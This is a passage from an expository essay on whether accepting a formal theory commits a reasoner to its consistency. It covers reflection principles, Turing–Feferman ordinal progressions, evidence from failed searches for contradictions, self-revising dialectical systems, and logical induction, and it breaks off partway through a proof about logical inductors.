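1. The reasoner is certain of T's axioms, under a description that it recognises as a description of things it accepts.
2. Suppose it could still have mathematical grounds for doubting □φ → φ. Then there is a plausible scenario in which φ has a proof from the axioms but does not hold.
3. Any reason to doubt something that follows from the axioms is a reason to doubt at least one axiom. In this scenario, therefore, some axiom fails.
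4. The axioms are certain, so there is no such scenario, and the reasoner is in a position to be certain of □φ → φ.

The third step contains the assumption that T cannot supply. Q has only seven axioms, so for Q we can write the assumption as the arithmetic sentence "if Q's axioms hold and Q proves φ, then φ". Q cannot prove this when φ is 0 = 1, because it would then prove its own consistency. PA can prove it, so the argument is sound for Q but relies on a stronger theory. For PA, no single sentence of arithmetic states that all the axioms hold, so the step seems to need the notion of truth. Brauer replies that talk of sentences "holding" is only a vivid way to describe how reasons for doubt are related, and that the reasoner need not be able to state those reasons. This may explain how a reasoner can be committed to something it cannot argue for, but it does not give the reasoner an argument.

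If Brauer is right, certainty about T extends to T plus local reflection for T, then to local reflection for that extended theory, and so on. So nobody can be certain that any particular theory with listable axioms contains exactly the mathematically certain sentences, because the theory's consistency would then also be certain, and the theory does not prove it.

The argument is hard to extend to theories that we merely have good reasons to believe. Suppose that anyone justified in believing some axioms could also be justified in believing whatever follows from them. An inconsistent theory implies 0 = 1, which nobody is ever justified in believing, so nobody could be justified in believing the theory, however good the evidence for it looked. Brauer concludes that the argument probably needs a standard of justification close to certainty.

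### Two conditions on commitment

In *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, Łełyk and Nicolai derive the commitment to uniform reflection from two simpler principles. Let I(T) be the set of sentences that accepting T commits a reasoner to, including all their consequences. The principles use the weak arithmetic EA as an uncontroversial way to check facts about axioms and proofs.

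- **Invariance:** if a simple procedure turns every proof in T′ into a proof of the same sentence in T, and EA proves that it does, then I(T) contains everything in I(T′).
- **Axiomatic reflection:** if EA proves that φ(x) is an axiom of T for every number x, then I(T) contains "for all x, φ(x)".

Under invariance, for example, adding the redundant axiom 0 = 0 to PA does not change anyone's commitments. Axiomatic reflection is weaker than uniform reflection because it covers only T's axioms, which one can identify by calculation, rather than all its theorems.

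Suppose T includes EA, and take any formula φ(x). Uniform reflection for φ follows in four steps:

1. For any numbers p and x, let R(p, x) be the sentence "if p codes a T-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". T proves every such sentence, either from the proof that p codes or by calculating that p codes none, and EA can prove that this always works.
2. Let T′ be EA with all the sentences R(p, x) as extra axioms. We can turn any proof in T′ into a proof in T by replacing each extra axiom with its T-proof. By invariance, I(T) contains everything in I(T′).
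3. EA proves that R(p, x) is an axiom of T′ for all p and x. By axiomatic reflection, I(T′) contains "for all p and x, R(p, x)", and so does I(T).
4. This sentence implies that for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x). That is uniform reflection for φ.

Invariance alone allows I(T) to be just T, and axiomatic reflection alone adds no theorems to PA in its usual presentation. Together, the two principles require uniform reflection. They require nothing stronger, because T plus uniform reflection for T satisfies both.

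Axiomatic reflection requires EA to prove one general statement about the axioms. If separate proofs for each number were enough, a reasoner's commitments would depend on facts it might not know. For example, suppose we add to PA every true sentence of the form Con(ZFC)(n). PA already proves each of these by calculation, so this is just another way of presenting PA. If ZFC is consistent, EA can prove for each n that Con(ZFC)(n) is one of the axioms. If those separate proofs were enough, accepting PA would commit a reasoner to Con(ZFC). Axiomatic reflection does not have this consequence, because EA cannot prove the general statement that all these sentences are axioms.

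Łełyk and Nicolai argue that both principles preserve justification, so anyone justified in believing T is also justified in believing uniform reflection for T. The argument is weakest where it combines the two principles. If p codes a proof of something false, T proves R(p, x) from that same proof. T′ then treats R(p, x) as an axiom, and axiomatic reflection generalises over all such axioms as though each had been accepted independently. A reasoner that doubts T's soundness could therefore accept axiomatic reflection for PA's original axioms but reject it for T′.

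The principles can also give someone who accepts a consistent theory contradictory commitments. Anyone who accepts PA + ¬Con(PA) is committed to uniform reflection for that theory, which implies Con(PA) and so contradicts the axiom ¬Con(PA). Łełyk and Nicolai accept this kind of result because they do not claim that such theories have interesting commitments.

### Entitlement without justification

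Solomon Feferman described reflection as a way to find out what one ought to accept once one accepts a theory. Horsten rejects the "ought" but argues that a person can come to know Con(PA) by reflection without justifying it. The process has three stages:

1. The person notices that they are disposed to believe PA's axioms, including any induction axiom someone shows them, and to accept the rules of logic. By induction on the length of proofs, they conclude that they are disposed to believe everything PA proves.
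2. They realise that their commitment to PA would collapse if they derived a contradiction. They can now become more cautious about PA or keep their full commitment and form the belief that PA is consistent.
3. They work out that the arithmetical sentence Con(PA) expresses this consistency, and so come to believe a new statement about numbers.

Because no justification supports the new belief at the second stage, Horsten appeals to entitlement, a notion developed by the philosopher Crispin Wright. We are entitled to rely on a presupposition of an inquiry if we have no sufficient reason to doubt it and any attempt to justify it would depend on presuppositions no more secure. Wright's main example is the existence of an external world, which we presuppose whenever we learn something through our senses. Wright thinks entitlement permits us only to trust a presupposition, but Horsten thinks it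 also permits us to believe it.

This entitlement depends on having a justification for the axioms. A person might believe a guru's teachings only because they assume the guru is holy. If they notice that they rely on the guru, they might come to believe that the guru is reliable, but they would not be entitled to that belief.

Becoming more cautious is also rational. Horsten knows mathematicians who are not confident that ZFC will never yield a contradiction, though they have no idea where one might arise. But Horsten considers it irrational to give every axiom the highest possible degree of belief while also treating a contradiction as a real possibility.

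This process does not test whether PA is consistent. Someone with good but misleading evidence for an inconsistent theory could go through the same stages, and Horsten counts the resulting belief as knowledge only if the person already knows the axioms. Łełyk and Nicolai deny that uniform reflection meets Wright's condition on presuppositions, because they think their two principles justify it from a more secure starting point. The disagreement is therefore about whether those principles are more secure than uniform reflection.

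Horsten defends only the step to consistency, which is not enough for agents that build successors with more complicated goals.

### Positions that stop at their own theory

Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent reason for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept more than its axioms imply. Dean offers two examples, either of which would be enough to refute the thesis in its general form.

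In 1981 the philosopher William Tait identified finitism with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). A finitist understands numbers as finite sequences and accepts functions built up by repeating operations they already understand. Viewed from outside finitism, the theorems a finitist can accept are exactly those of PRA. But the finitist has no general concept of a function, so they can recognise each principle of PRA as valid when they meet it but cannot state that all of them are.

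The other is PA, which Daniel Isaacson takes to capture the truths we can see directly from our grasp of the natural numbers, together with what follows from them. Con(PA) is also a statement about numbers, but to see that it is true we have to recognise that it is about proofs and know that PA is consistent. Our grasp of the numbers alone is not enough for this.

Dean also objects that adding reflection can greatly strengthen a theory. Over EA, uniform reflection for EA is equivalent to induction for every formula of arithmetic, so adding it to EA gives PA. Someone might accept EA precisely because they trust induction only for simple properties, but the thesis implies that they are committed to all of PA.

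Brauer replies to the finitist example that the thesis applies only to someone who accepts a theory under a description of its axioms, whereas the finitist accepts each part of PRA but has no description of the whole. Łełyk and Nicolai add that any justification for PRA as a whole would also support statements that PRA cannot prove. Horsten instead concludes from the example that accepting a theory does not by itself oblige anyone to accept its consistency, because the finitist refuses the induction in the first stage of reflection and is not irrational to do so.

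Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the most general form of the thesis. A very intelligent animal might understand PA's axioms and reason with them without a general concept of proof. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have this concept. Łełyk and Nicolai concede less, arguing that nobody can accept PA without knowing what counts as one of its axioms, and that this is enough for their derivation. But the sentences R(p, x) are about proofs as well as axioms, so Brauer's restriction seems necessary.

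Nicolai and Piazza (2019) propose a compromise in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*. On their account, accepting a theory always commits one to certain minimal soundness requirements, which they state using a new truth predicate. These requirements imply no new statements in the theory's own language, so they do not imply Con(T), and a finitist can accept them without accepting any arithmetic beyond PRA.

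The agents that build successors can describe their own theories and reason about proofs, so they cannot avoid a commitment to consistency in the way the finitist does. They could still adopt Isaacson's view that their reasons for accepting PA do not extend to Con(PA).

### Climbing through the ordinals

If accepting T commits a reasoner to Con(T), then accepting T + Con(T) should commit it to that theory's consistency too. Alan Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), asked what a reasoner could prove by repeating this step. The first stages are the theories Tₖ from the stack of agents, now starting from T instead of PA. T_ω combines these theories, the next stage adds Con(T_ω), and the process continues through the ordinals.

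To write down Con(T_ω), we need a formula that defines the axioms of T_ω, which in effect requires a program that lists the earlier stages. This program serves as a notation for the ordinal ω. Programs that list the same stages can yield consistency statements of different strengths.

Turing proved that if every number has a property that a calculation can check, then the statement that every number has it is provable at stage ω + 1 under some notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that the same trick works without ordinals. Let θ be the statement that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose we count a sentence as an axiom if it is an axiom of PA, or if it is 0 = 1 and θ has a counterexample. This definition gives exactly the axioms of PA if θ is true, and an inconsistent theory if θ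 is false. PA can prove this, so if we add to PA the statement that the theory defined this way is consistent, we can prove θ.

Turing's proof uses the same trick in a notation for ω. The program lists the usual stages while it checks θ for each number in turn. If it finds a counterexample, it adds to the list a theory that proves the consistency of everything on the list combined. By Gödel's theorem, the combined theory would then be inconsistent. So its consistency, which is an axiom at stage ω + 1, implies θ. This proof of θ does not use the consistency axioms from the earlier stages.

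Turing also conjectured that iterating local reflection would yield every true sentence of arithmetic, but Feferman refuted this in 1962. Each instance of local reflection has the form □φ → φ, where □ stands for provability at some stage. If that stage proves φ, the instance adds nothing. If it does not, the instance follows from ¬□φ, which is a true statement that every number has a certain checkable property. Everything provable at any stage therefore follows from T plus all true statements of this kind, but some truths of the form "for every x there is a y" do not.

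Feferman's completeness theorem states that uniform reflection does succeed. For every true sentence of arithmetic, there is a notation along which iterated uniform reflection over PA proves it, and the ordinal can always be smaller than ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a shorter one:

1. For any sentence φ, they construct a program that computes an ordering L of numbers. L is a well-ordering, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence, exactly when φ is true.
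2. They show that PA together with induction along L proves φ.
3. They show that iterating uniform reflection along L, and then once more, proves every instance of induction along L.

If φ is true, then L represents an ordinal and all the theories built along it are sound. Pakhomov and colleagues also found how long the iteration has to be if we allow any ordering that a program can compute. For true sentences with three alternating quantifiers, beginning with "for all", ω + 1 steps are enough. Sentences with five need ω² + 1 steps, and the pattern continues. These bounds are the best possible.

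### Why completeness gives no method

Feferman's theorem does not specify which notation a reasoner should use. Suppose the reasoner wants to know whether φ is true and constructs the ordering L. Before it can trust the theories built along L, it has to know that L is a well-ordering, which holds exactly when φ is true. In general, recognising a suitable notation is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence it helps to prove is true.

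A carelessly chosen notation can also lead to inconsistency. A program can list theories starting with one that proves the consistency of all of them combined. The combined theory then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and so is the first theory on the list. The reasoner therefore has to trust the notation as well as the axioms.

A program can list the theorems of the theory at any single notation, so by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that theory, if consistent, leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Feferman showed that the theories along some infinite paths through the notations together prove every arithmetical truth. But identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* explains.

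A reasoner can avoid these tricks by using only natural notations, which have no answers built into them. The number of steps then reflects the strength of the resulting theory. In later work, Łełyk and Nicolai applied their commitment operator repeatedly along a fixed notation and showed that this yields at least every stage of uniform reflection below ω². They conjecture that it reaches ω^ω.

Even with a natural notation, every step requires the reasoner to adopt an axiom that its current theory does not prove. Adding Con(T) to a sound theory T gives another sound theory, but if T is only consistent, the addition can produce a contradiction, as it does for PA + ¬Con(PA). A reasoner that adopts Con(T) therefore needs more confidence in T than Con(T) expresses. Adopting Con(T) lets the reasoner approve a successor that uses T for simple goals, but the same question then arises for T + Con(T).

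## Evidence for consistency from failed searches for a contradiction

A reasoner needs confidence in T before it adopts Con(T). That confidence usually comes partly from the experience of people who have used T for years without finding a contradiction. A reasoner can learn from this experience without adding any axioms.

### Presuming consistency

The simplest method is to believe that a theory is consistent until a contradiction turns up. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* describes a program that does this. It starts with the answer "consistent" and goes through the theory's proofs one by one. If it reaches a contradiction, it changes its answer to "inconsistent" and stops.

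This learner is right in the limit, meaning that from some point on its answer is correct and never changes. If T is consistent, the answer is correct from the start. If T is inconsistent, the program reaches a proof of a contradiction after finitely many steps. It changes its answer at most once, but it can never report that "consistent" is its final answer. Andrews and San Mauro (2025) point out in *Comparing Dialectical Systems* that no finite stage of such a search certifies consistency.

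No program can start with "inconsistent", switch at most once to "consistent", and be right in the limit for every theory. If one could, we could run it alongside the program that starts with "consistent" and switches if it finds a contradiction. Exactly one of the two would eventually switch, and we would then know whether the theory was consistent. But no program can decide this for every theory.

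### No computable limit on the search

No program can decide, for every theory, whether it is consistent. Take Q, which is PA without induction, and add the axiom "program p never halts". If p does halt, Q can prove this by following the computation, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If p never halts, all the axioms are true, so the theory is consistent. A program that could decide consistency could therefore decide whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no program can do this.

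We therefore cannot calculate how long to search. Suppose that, for some computable function f, every inconsistent theory with axioms n symbols long had a contradiction of at most f(n) symbols. We could then decide whether such a theory is consistent by checking every candidate proof up to that limit. So for any computable f, however fast it grows, the shortest contradiction in some inconsistent theory is longer than f(n). A limit does exist for each n, because only finitely many theories have axioms of that length, but no program can compute it for every n.

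If PA is consistent, it cannot prove such a limit for itself either. Suppose it proved, for some particular number N, that any inconsistency in PA would show up in a proof of at most N symbols. PA also proves Con(PA)(N), which says that no proof of that length reaches a contradiction, because the finitely many candidates can be checked one by one. PA would then prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

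### Theories that failed

Several well-known logicians have proposed theories that turned out to be inconsistent. The table gives five cases from Zach's *Famous logicians and their inconsistent theories*.

| Theory | Who refuted it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gottlob Frege's logic, 1893 | Bertrand Russell, 1902 | 9 years |
| Alonzo Church's logic, 1932, revised in 1933 | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 | 2 years from the revision |
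| The set theory in W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, 1940 | Rosser, 1942 | 2 years |
| Per Martin-Löf's type theory, 1971 | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 | 1 year |
| Some of Newton da Costa's set theories, from the 1960s | Ayda Arruda, 1985 | About 20 years |

Da Costa's case is unusual because he designed his logic so that a contradiction would not imply every other statement. Arruda showed that some of the theories built on it proved every statement anyway.

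Russell, Rosser and Girard looked for ways to reproduce a known kind of paradox instead of working through all the proofs in order. Frege's Basic Law V in effect gave every property a set of exactly the things that have it. Russell applied it to the property of not being a member of oneself, and the resulting set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Rosser derived the Burali-Forti paradox in Quine's system. In this paradox, the collection of all ordinals, taken in order, would have its own ordinal, which would have to be larger than every ordinal. Martin-Löf's theory had a type of all types, including itself, which Girard used to construct a similar paradox.

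Claims of inconsistency can also fail. Chow notes that in 2011 Nelson claimed a contradiction not only in PA but also in a small fragment of PRA, the finitist's arithmetic, which many logicians regard as especially safe. When Nelson later withdrew the claim, he said that the consistency of PA was still an open problem.

Patrick Brosnan produced a derivation of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms that passed the proof checker Metamath. It used the axiom that x < y exactly when there is a z with y = x + z′. Replacing y with z gives "x < z exactly when there is a z with z = x + z′". No z satisfies this equation, so no number would be less than any other, which contradicts 0 < 1. The rules of logic forbid this replacement, but Metamath allows it unless the user explicitly prohibits it. The derivation revealed a mistake in the computer version of the axioms and gave no evidence about PA itself.

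### What PA's record supports

How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability we gave to T's being inconsistent before the search, and let q be the probability that the search would have found a contradiction if there was one. After the search fails, the probability that T is inconsistent is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p).

Suppose a theory has probability p of being inconsistent, and a search has probability q of finding a contradiction if one exists. If p is 10% and q is 90%, a failed search lowers the probability of inconsistency to about 1%. If q is only 1%, the probability falls only to 9.9%, so we have learned almost nothing. No computable function limits how long the shortest contradiction in an inconsistent theory can be, so there is no general formula for how long a search must be to make q high.

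The case for PA is that q should be high. Most of the failed theories in the table lasted less than ten years, while mathematicians have reasoned with PA's axioms since the nineteenth century. A contradiction in PA would also be one in ZFC, so all the work done in set theory without finding one also counts in PA's favour.

Ordinary analysis provides further evidence that PA is consistent. Chow reports Harvey Friedman's result, announced but not formally published, that if PA is inconsistent, so is a system consisting of a weak base theory and a version of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. This version says that every bounded infinite sequence of rational numbers has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. Mathematicians use the theorem routinely, and it has not led them to a contradiction.

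We might also think that p should be lower for PA than for the theories that failed, because most of those were new and meant to serve as a foundation for large parts of mathematics, whereas PA deals only with the natural numbers. The philosopher Allen Hazen defends such ambition in *Davis's honor Roll* (Hazen, 2003), arguing that someone working on foundations who doesn't at least risk inconsistency isn't being general enough.

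The main objection is that the proofs people examine are a poor sample of all proofs. They are short, and they seldom need induction for formulas with many alternations of "for all" and "there exists". Hazen (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis vs The Turing Thesis*, observes that some mistakes might appear only in deductions too large to write down.

A theory with this problem is easy to construct. Let n be 10¹⁰⁰, and let G(n) be the sentence from the discussion of proof lengths that amounts to "G(n) has no PA-proof with n or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, G(n) is true, and PA can prove it by checking every candidate proof. PA + ¬G(n) is therefore inconsistent. But we can turn any contradiction in this theory into a PA-proof of G(n) that is not much longer, and every such proof has more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write the contradiction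 down.

A logician would recognise ¬G(n) as a suspicious axiom, and nothing in PA looks like it. But we can't infer from the historical record how rare long contradictions are. A theory gets onto the list of failures only if its contradiction is short enough for someone to find, while one with a very long contradiction would still seem consistent. The times in the table are therefore biased towards early discovery. The record is good evidence that PA has no short contradiction resembling a known paradox, but much weaker evidence for Con(PA).

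Chow illustrates the difference with a strict formalist, someone who can check proofs but does not think the symbols in them refer to anything. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Most mathematicians know it will fail because they know a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The formalist has only a well-confirmed theory that it will fail, like physicists' belief that information cannot travel faster than light.

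In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency using only PRA and the principle that no program can produce an endlessly decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀. For anyone who accepts this principle, the proof explains why no search will find a contradiction in PA. If someone rejects the principle and the other consistency proofs, their only evidence is that past searches have failed.

### Reasoners that revise their axioms

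The learner described above only reports a contradiction. A reasoner that relies on T also has to decide what to give up, because an inconsistent T proves everything. In the 1970s the logician Roberto Magari modelled this process with what he called dialectical systems. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and error mathematics*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Provisionally accept the next sentence on a fixed list.
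2. Derive consequences from the accepted sentences, going a little further at each stage.
3. If a contradiction appears, find the shortest initial part of the list that produces it, and reject the last sentence in that part.
4. Cancel all decisions about later sentences and consider those sentences again.

The system can reject the first sentence at most once. It can reject the second at most twice, once before and once after rejecting the first, and the limit doubles with each further sentence. The decision on each sentence therefore eventually stops changing, provided the rules of derivation are consistent. The final theses, the sentences the system accepts permanently, are also consistent, because a contradiction among them would use only finitely many, and the system would find it and reject one of them.

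Suppose PA's axioms are built into the rules of derivation and the list contains every sentence of arithmetic. If PA is consistent, the final theses then include either φ or ¬φ for every φ, but the order of the list affects which one. If either Con(PA) or ¬Con(PA) is the first sentence on the list, the system accepts it permanently. This is true even of ¬Con(PA), because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and so no contradiction will ever force a revision.

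Some systems can also replace a sentence instead of rejecting it. Andrews and San Mauro give the example of replacing "all prime numbers are odd" with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd" because of the counterexample 2. They prove that systems that can both reject and replace sentences can reach some sets of final theses that systems that can only replace them cannot. However, a system may go on replacing a sentence forever, and no program can always tell whether this will happen.

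Robert Jeroslow introduced a more general model, experimental logics, in 1975. *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977) defines an experimental logic as a computable rule that determines, for each time t and sentence φ, whether the reasoner accepts φ at t. A sentence is recurring if the reasoner accepts it at infinitely many times, and stable if the reasoner accepts it at all but finitely many times. The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable, in which case its theorems are the stable sentences. A set of sentences can be the theorems of a convergent experimental logic exactly when some program can learn in the limit which sentences belong to it. Hilary Putnam had studied such sets in 1965, calling them "trial and error predicates".

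There may be no program that lists these theorems, so Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not apply directly, but Jeroslow proved a similar limit. Let H be a consistent, convergent experimental logic whose theorems include those of PA and everything that follows from H's own theorems. Then H fails to prove some true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check whether any given number has P.

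Suppose H proved all such truths. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "after some time, H never accepts D again". There are two cases:

- If D is not a theorem of H, there is a time t after which H never accepts D. "H never accepts D after t" is a truth of the simple kind, so H proves it. D follows, so D is a theorem after all.
- If D is a theorem of H, there is a time t after which H always accepts D. H proves this too. But it implies that D is false, so H is inconsistent.

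Both cases are impossible, so H must miss one of these truths. The missing truth is that H's opinion about D has settled by time t. Like the simple learner, H reaches a final answer but cannot always confirm that it is final.

The theorem also applies to a dialectical system that decides every sentence of arithmetic. Such a system fails to accept some true sentence of the simple kind, so it must accept that sentence's negation. This negation is false, but the system accepts it permanently, and no contradiction will ever reveal the error.

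Godziszewski goes further and concludes that sentences PA leaves undecided cannot be learned, which is too strong for individual sentences. A reasoner can presume that every number has some checkable property until it finds a counterexample, and it will be right in the limit. It cannot, however, learn everything that follows from PA and all the true claims of this kind. It might keep deriving a sentence φ from claims that later turn out to be false, so that φ is recurring but never stable.

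### Consistency as a stable conclusion

*The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Hazen, 2006) discusses a version of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind is not a machine. In this version, people can know that their mathematics is ultimately consistent because they would revise their axioms if they found a contradiction, whereas a machine produces the theorems of a formal theory, which cannot prove its own consistency. Hazen replies that a machine could instead follow an experimental logic. Its output would then include retractions as well as theorems, and its permanent theorems might not form a theory that a program can list.

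Ozkural (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, objects that mathematicians do not know that their mathematics is consistent and have merely not found an obvious inconsistency. This is a good objection to the claim that people's present axioms are consistent. But the argument requires only that the conclusions people keep permanently be consistent, and a reasoner can sometimes prove the corresponding claim about itself.

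Let PAₙ be the fragment of PA with induction only for formulas of complexity n. Suppose that at each time t, a reasoner uses the strongest of the fragments PA₀ to PAₜ that has no proof of a contradiction in t or fewer symbols. It accepts whatever that fragment proves in t or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, the reasoner uses stronger and stronger fragments, and its stable conclusions are exactly the theorems of PA. If PA is inconsistent, the reasoner eventually settles on the strongest consistent fragment.

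PA proves that a sentence is a stable conclusion exactly when some consistent PAₙ proves it. *A smart child of Peano's* (1995) studies this notion of provability. Any finite number of stable conclusions follow from a single consistent PAₙ, so PA proves that they never lead to a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the reasoner's stable conclusions therefore include the statement "my stable conclusions are consistent". *Peano's Smart Children* (Visser 1989) studies systems of this kind, which have the same theorems as PA but also have a procedure for correcting themselves, and prove their own consistency.

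This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the reasoner cannot prove that it will keep all of PA's axioms. If it could, PA's consistency would follow from the consistency of what the reasoner finally accepts, and PA would prove Con(PA). The reasoner can therefore be certain that what it finally accepts is consistent, but not that its current axioms are consistent or that it will never have to revise them.

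Feferman's consistency proof only described PA's axioms as the ones that pass a consistency test. The reasoner here applies such a test and abandons fragments that fail it, so the proof gives us information about its behavior. But this assurance covers only the long run. Suppose PA is inconsistent, and an agent using this method prints each number it accepts as prime. At some time t, the agent might accept a proof that 4 is prime and print 4. That proof can be extended to a proof of a contradiction slightly more than t symbols long, so the agent soon abandons the fragment it was using, but only after printing 4.

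## How a logical inductor learns to trust its theory

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose confidence in a theory's consistency depends on what it has observed. A learner that presumes consistency, by contrast, gives the same answer even after a billion failed searches for a contradiction. The reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a separate program lists the theorems of a theory Γ, such as PA. If Γ is consistent, the reasoner comes to expect no contradiction within any limit that a program can compute, often long before anyone could check.

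### Uncertainty about what follows from the axioms

Suppose we know which program a computer is running but not what it will output. We may be unsure because we haven't seen the input, or because we haven't had time to work out what the program does with it. Probability theory handles the first kind of uncertainty well but does not allow the second. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. PA can prove this by calculation, so in PA it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The law therefore requires us to be as sure that the digit is 7 as we are that 1 + 1 = 2, even before we do the calculation.

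Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes a reasoner that obeys all the laws of probability and accepts PA. Its probabilities amount to a distribution over the models of PA, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it is true in a model drawn from that distribution. Theorems are true in every model, so they all have probability 1. If PA is consistent, the reasoner is certain of each bounded claim Con(PA)(n) from the start, so it can learn nothing from a search for contradictions. It can doubt only statements that PA leaves undecided, such as Con(PA).

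The usual argument for these laws treats probabilities as betting prices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that if a reasoner's prices break the laws, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved can also do this. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a weaker test. They consider only bookmakers with limited computing time, and the reasoner fails only if one of them can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

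### Prices, traders and exploitation

The deductive process is the program that lists the theorems. By day n it has produced a finite set Dₙ, and each day's set includes the previous one. For PA, we can let Dₙ contain every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of $0.75 corresponds to a probability of 75%. A program must be able to compute every price, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at those prices.

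A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day, which is a rule that turns the prices up to that day into orders to buy or sell. For example, one trader compares the price of φ with that of ¬¬φ ("not not φ"), then buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the difference in price. If φ costs $0.40 and ¬¬φ costs $0.60, it buys 0.2 shares of φ and sells 0.2 shares of ¬¬φ, which leaves it with $0.04. It keeps this profit whether φ is true or false, because the payoffs of the two trades cancel out.

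A trader must write its strategy for day n in time at most polynomial in n, and its orders must depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price never makes an order jump. Suppose χ is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. Without the continuity restriction, a trader could buy one share of χ below $0.50 and sell one share at or above $0.50, and so profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

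We judge whether a trader is making money by valuing its holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. Some plausible worlds contain mathematical errors that the deductive process has not yet ruled out, such as a wrong digit of π. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

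For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest plausible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, all its shares are worth $1, and it gains another $0.50 each day without further risk, so it exploits the prices.

A trader can also profit from sentences that Γ never decides. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader pays $5 for ten shares of φ at $0.20 each and ten of ψ at $0.30 each. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total.

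A logical inductor over Γ is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits relative to a deductive process that lists the theorems of Γ.

### How a program can find such prices

Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence, whose shares are priced at p dollars. The first trader buys 0.9 − p shares. The second buys 2 × (0.6 − p) shares, where a negative number means it sells. Together they order 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.70. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the reasoner ends up with no position and cannot lose money.

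With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so we can't solve for each price separately. Garrabrant and colleagues instead add up all the traders' orders and define a rule that adds to each price the net number of shares ordered, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. The rule is continuous because the traders' orders change continuously with the prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order for each sentence is zero, unless the traders are buying at $1 or selling at $0. They cannot profit from either trade in any world.

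The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough. On day n it accepts prices at which the combined orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, and the algorithm has to deal with all of them. It does so in three steps:

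1. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when the time given by the polynomial runs out. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
2. For each trader, it creates a version with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. Each version scales down its orders whenever they could lose more than its budget.
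3. It combines all these versions into a single trader, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b).

With these weights, the budgeted versions together can lose at most $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, one of its budgeted versions could too, and because the other versions' losses are limited, the combined trader would make unlimited profits. But the algorithm chooses prices that keep the combined trader's total gain below $1, so no trader on the list exploits them.

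The combined trader, which Oscar Cunningham calls a "super-bookie" in a comment on Yuan's article, takes far more than polynomial time to run. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out exactly. Their algorithm is computable but extremely slow.

### Learning to expect theorems

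The main result behind the inductor's trust in Γ is called provability induction. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems of Γ, and suppose a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 as n grows, no matter how long the theorems' proofs are.

To prove this, suppose instead that Pₙ(φₙ) is below $0.90 on infinitely many days. A trader can then proceed as follows:

1. Wait for a day n on which φₙ costs less than $0.90, and buy one share.
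2. Buy nothing more until the deductive process has established φₙ. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world.
3. Return to step 1.

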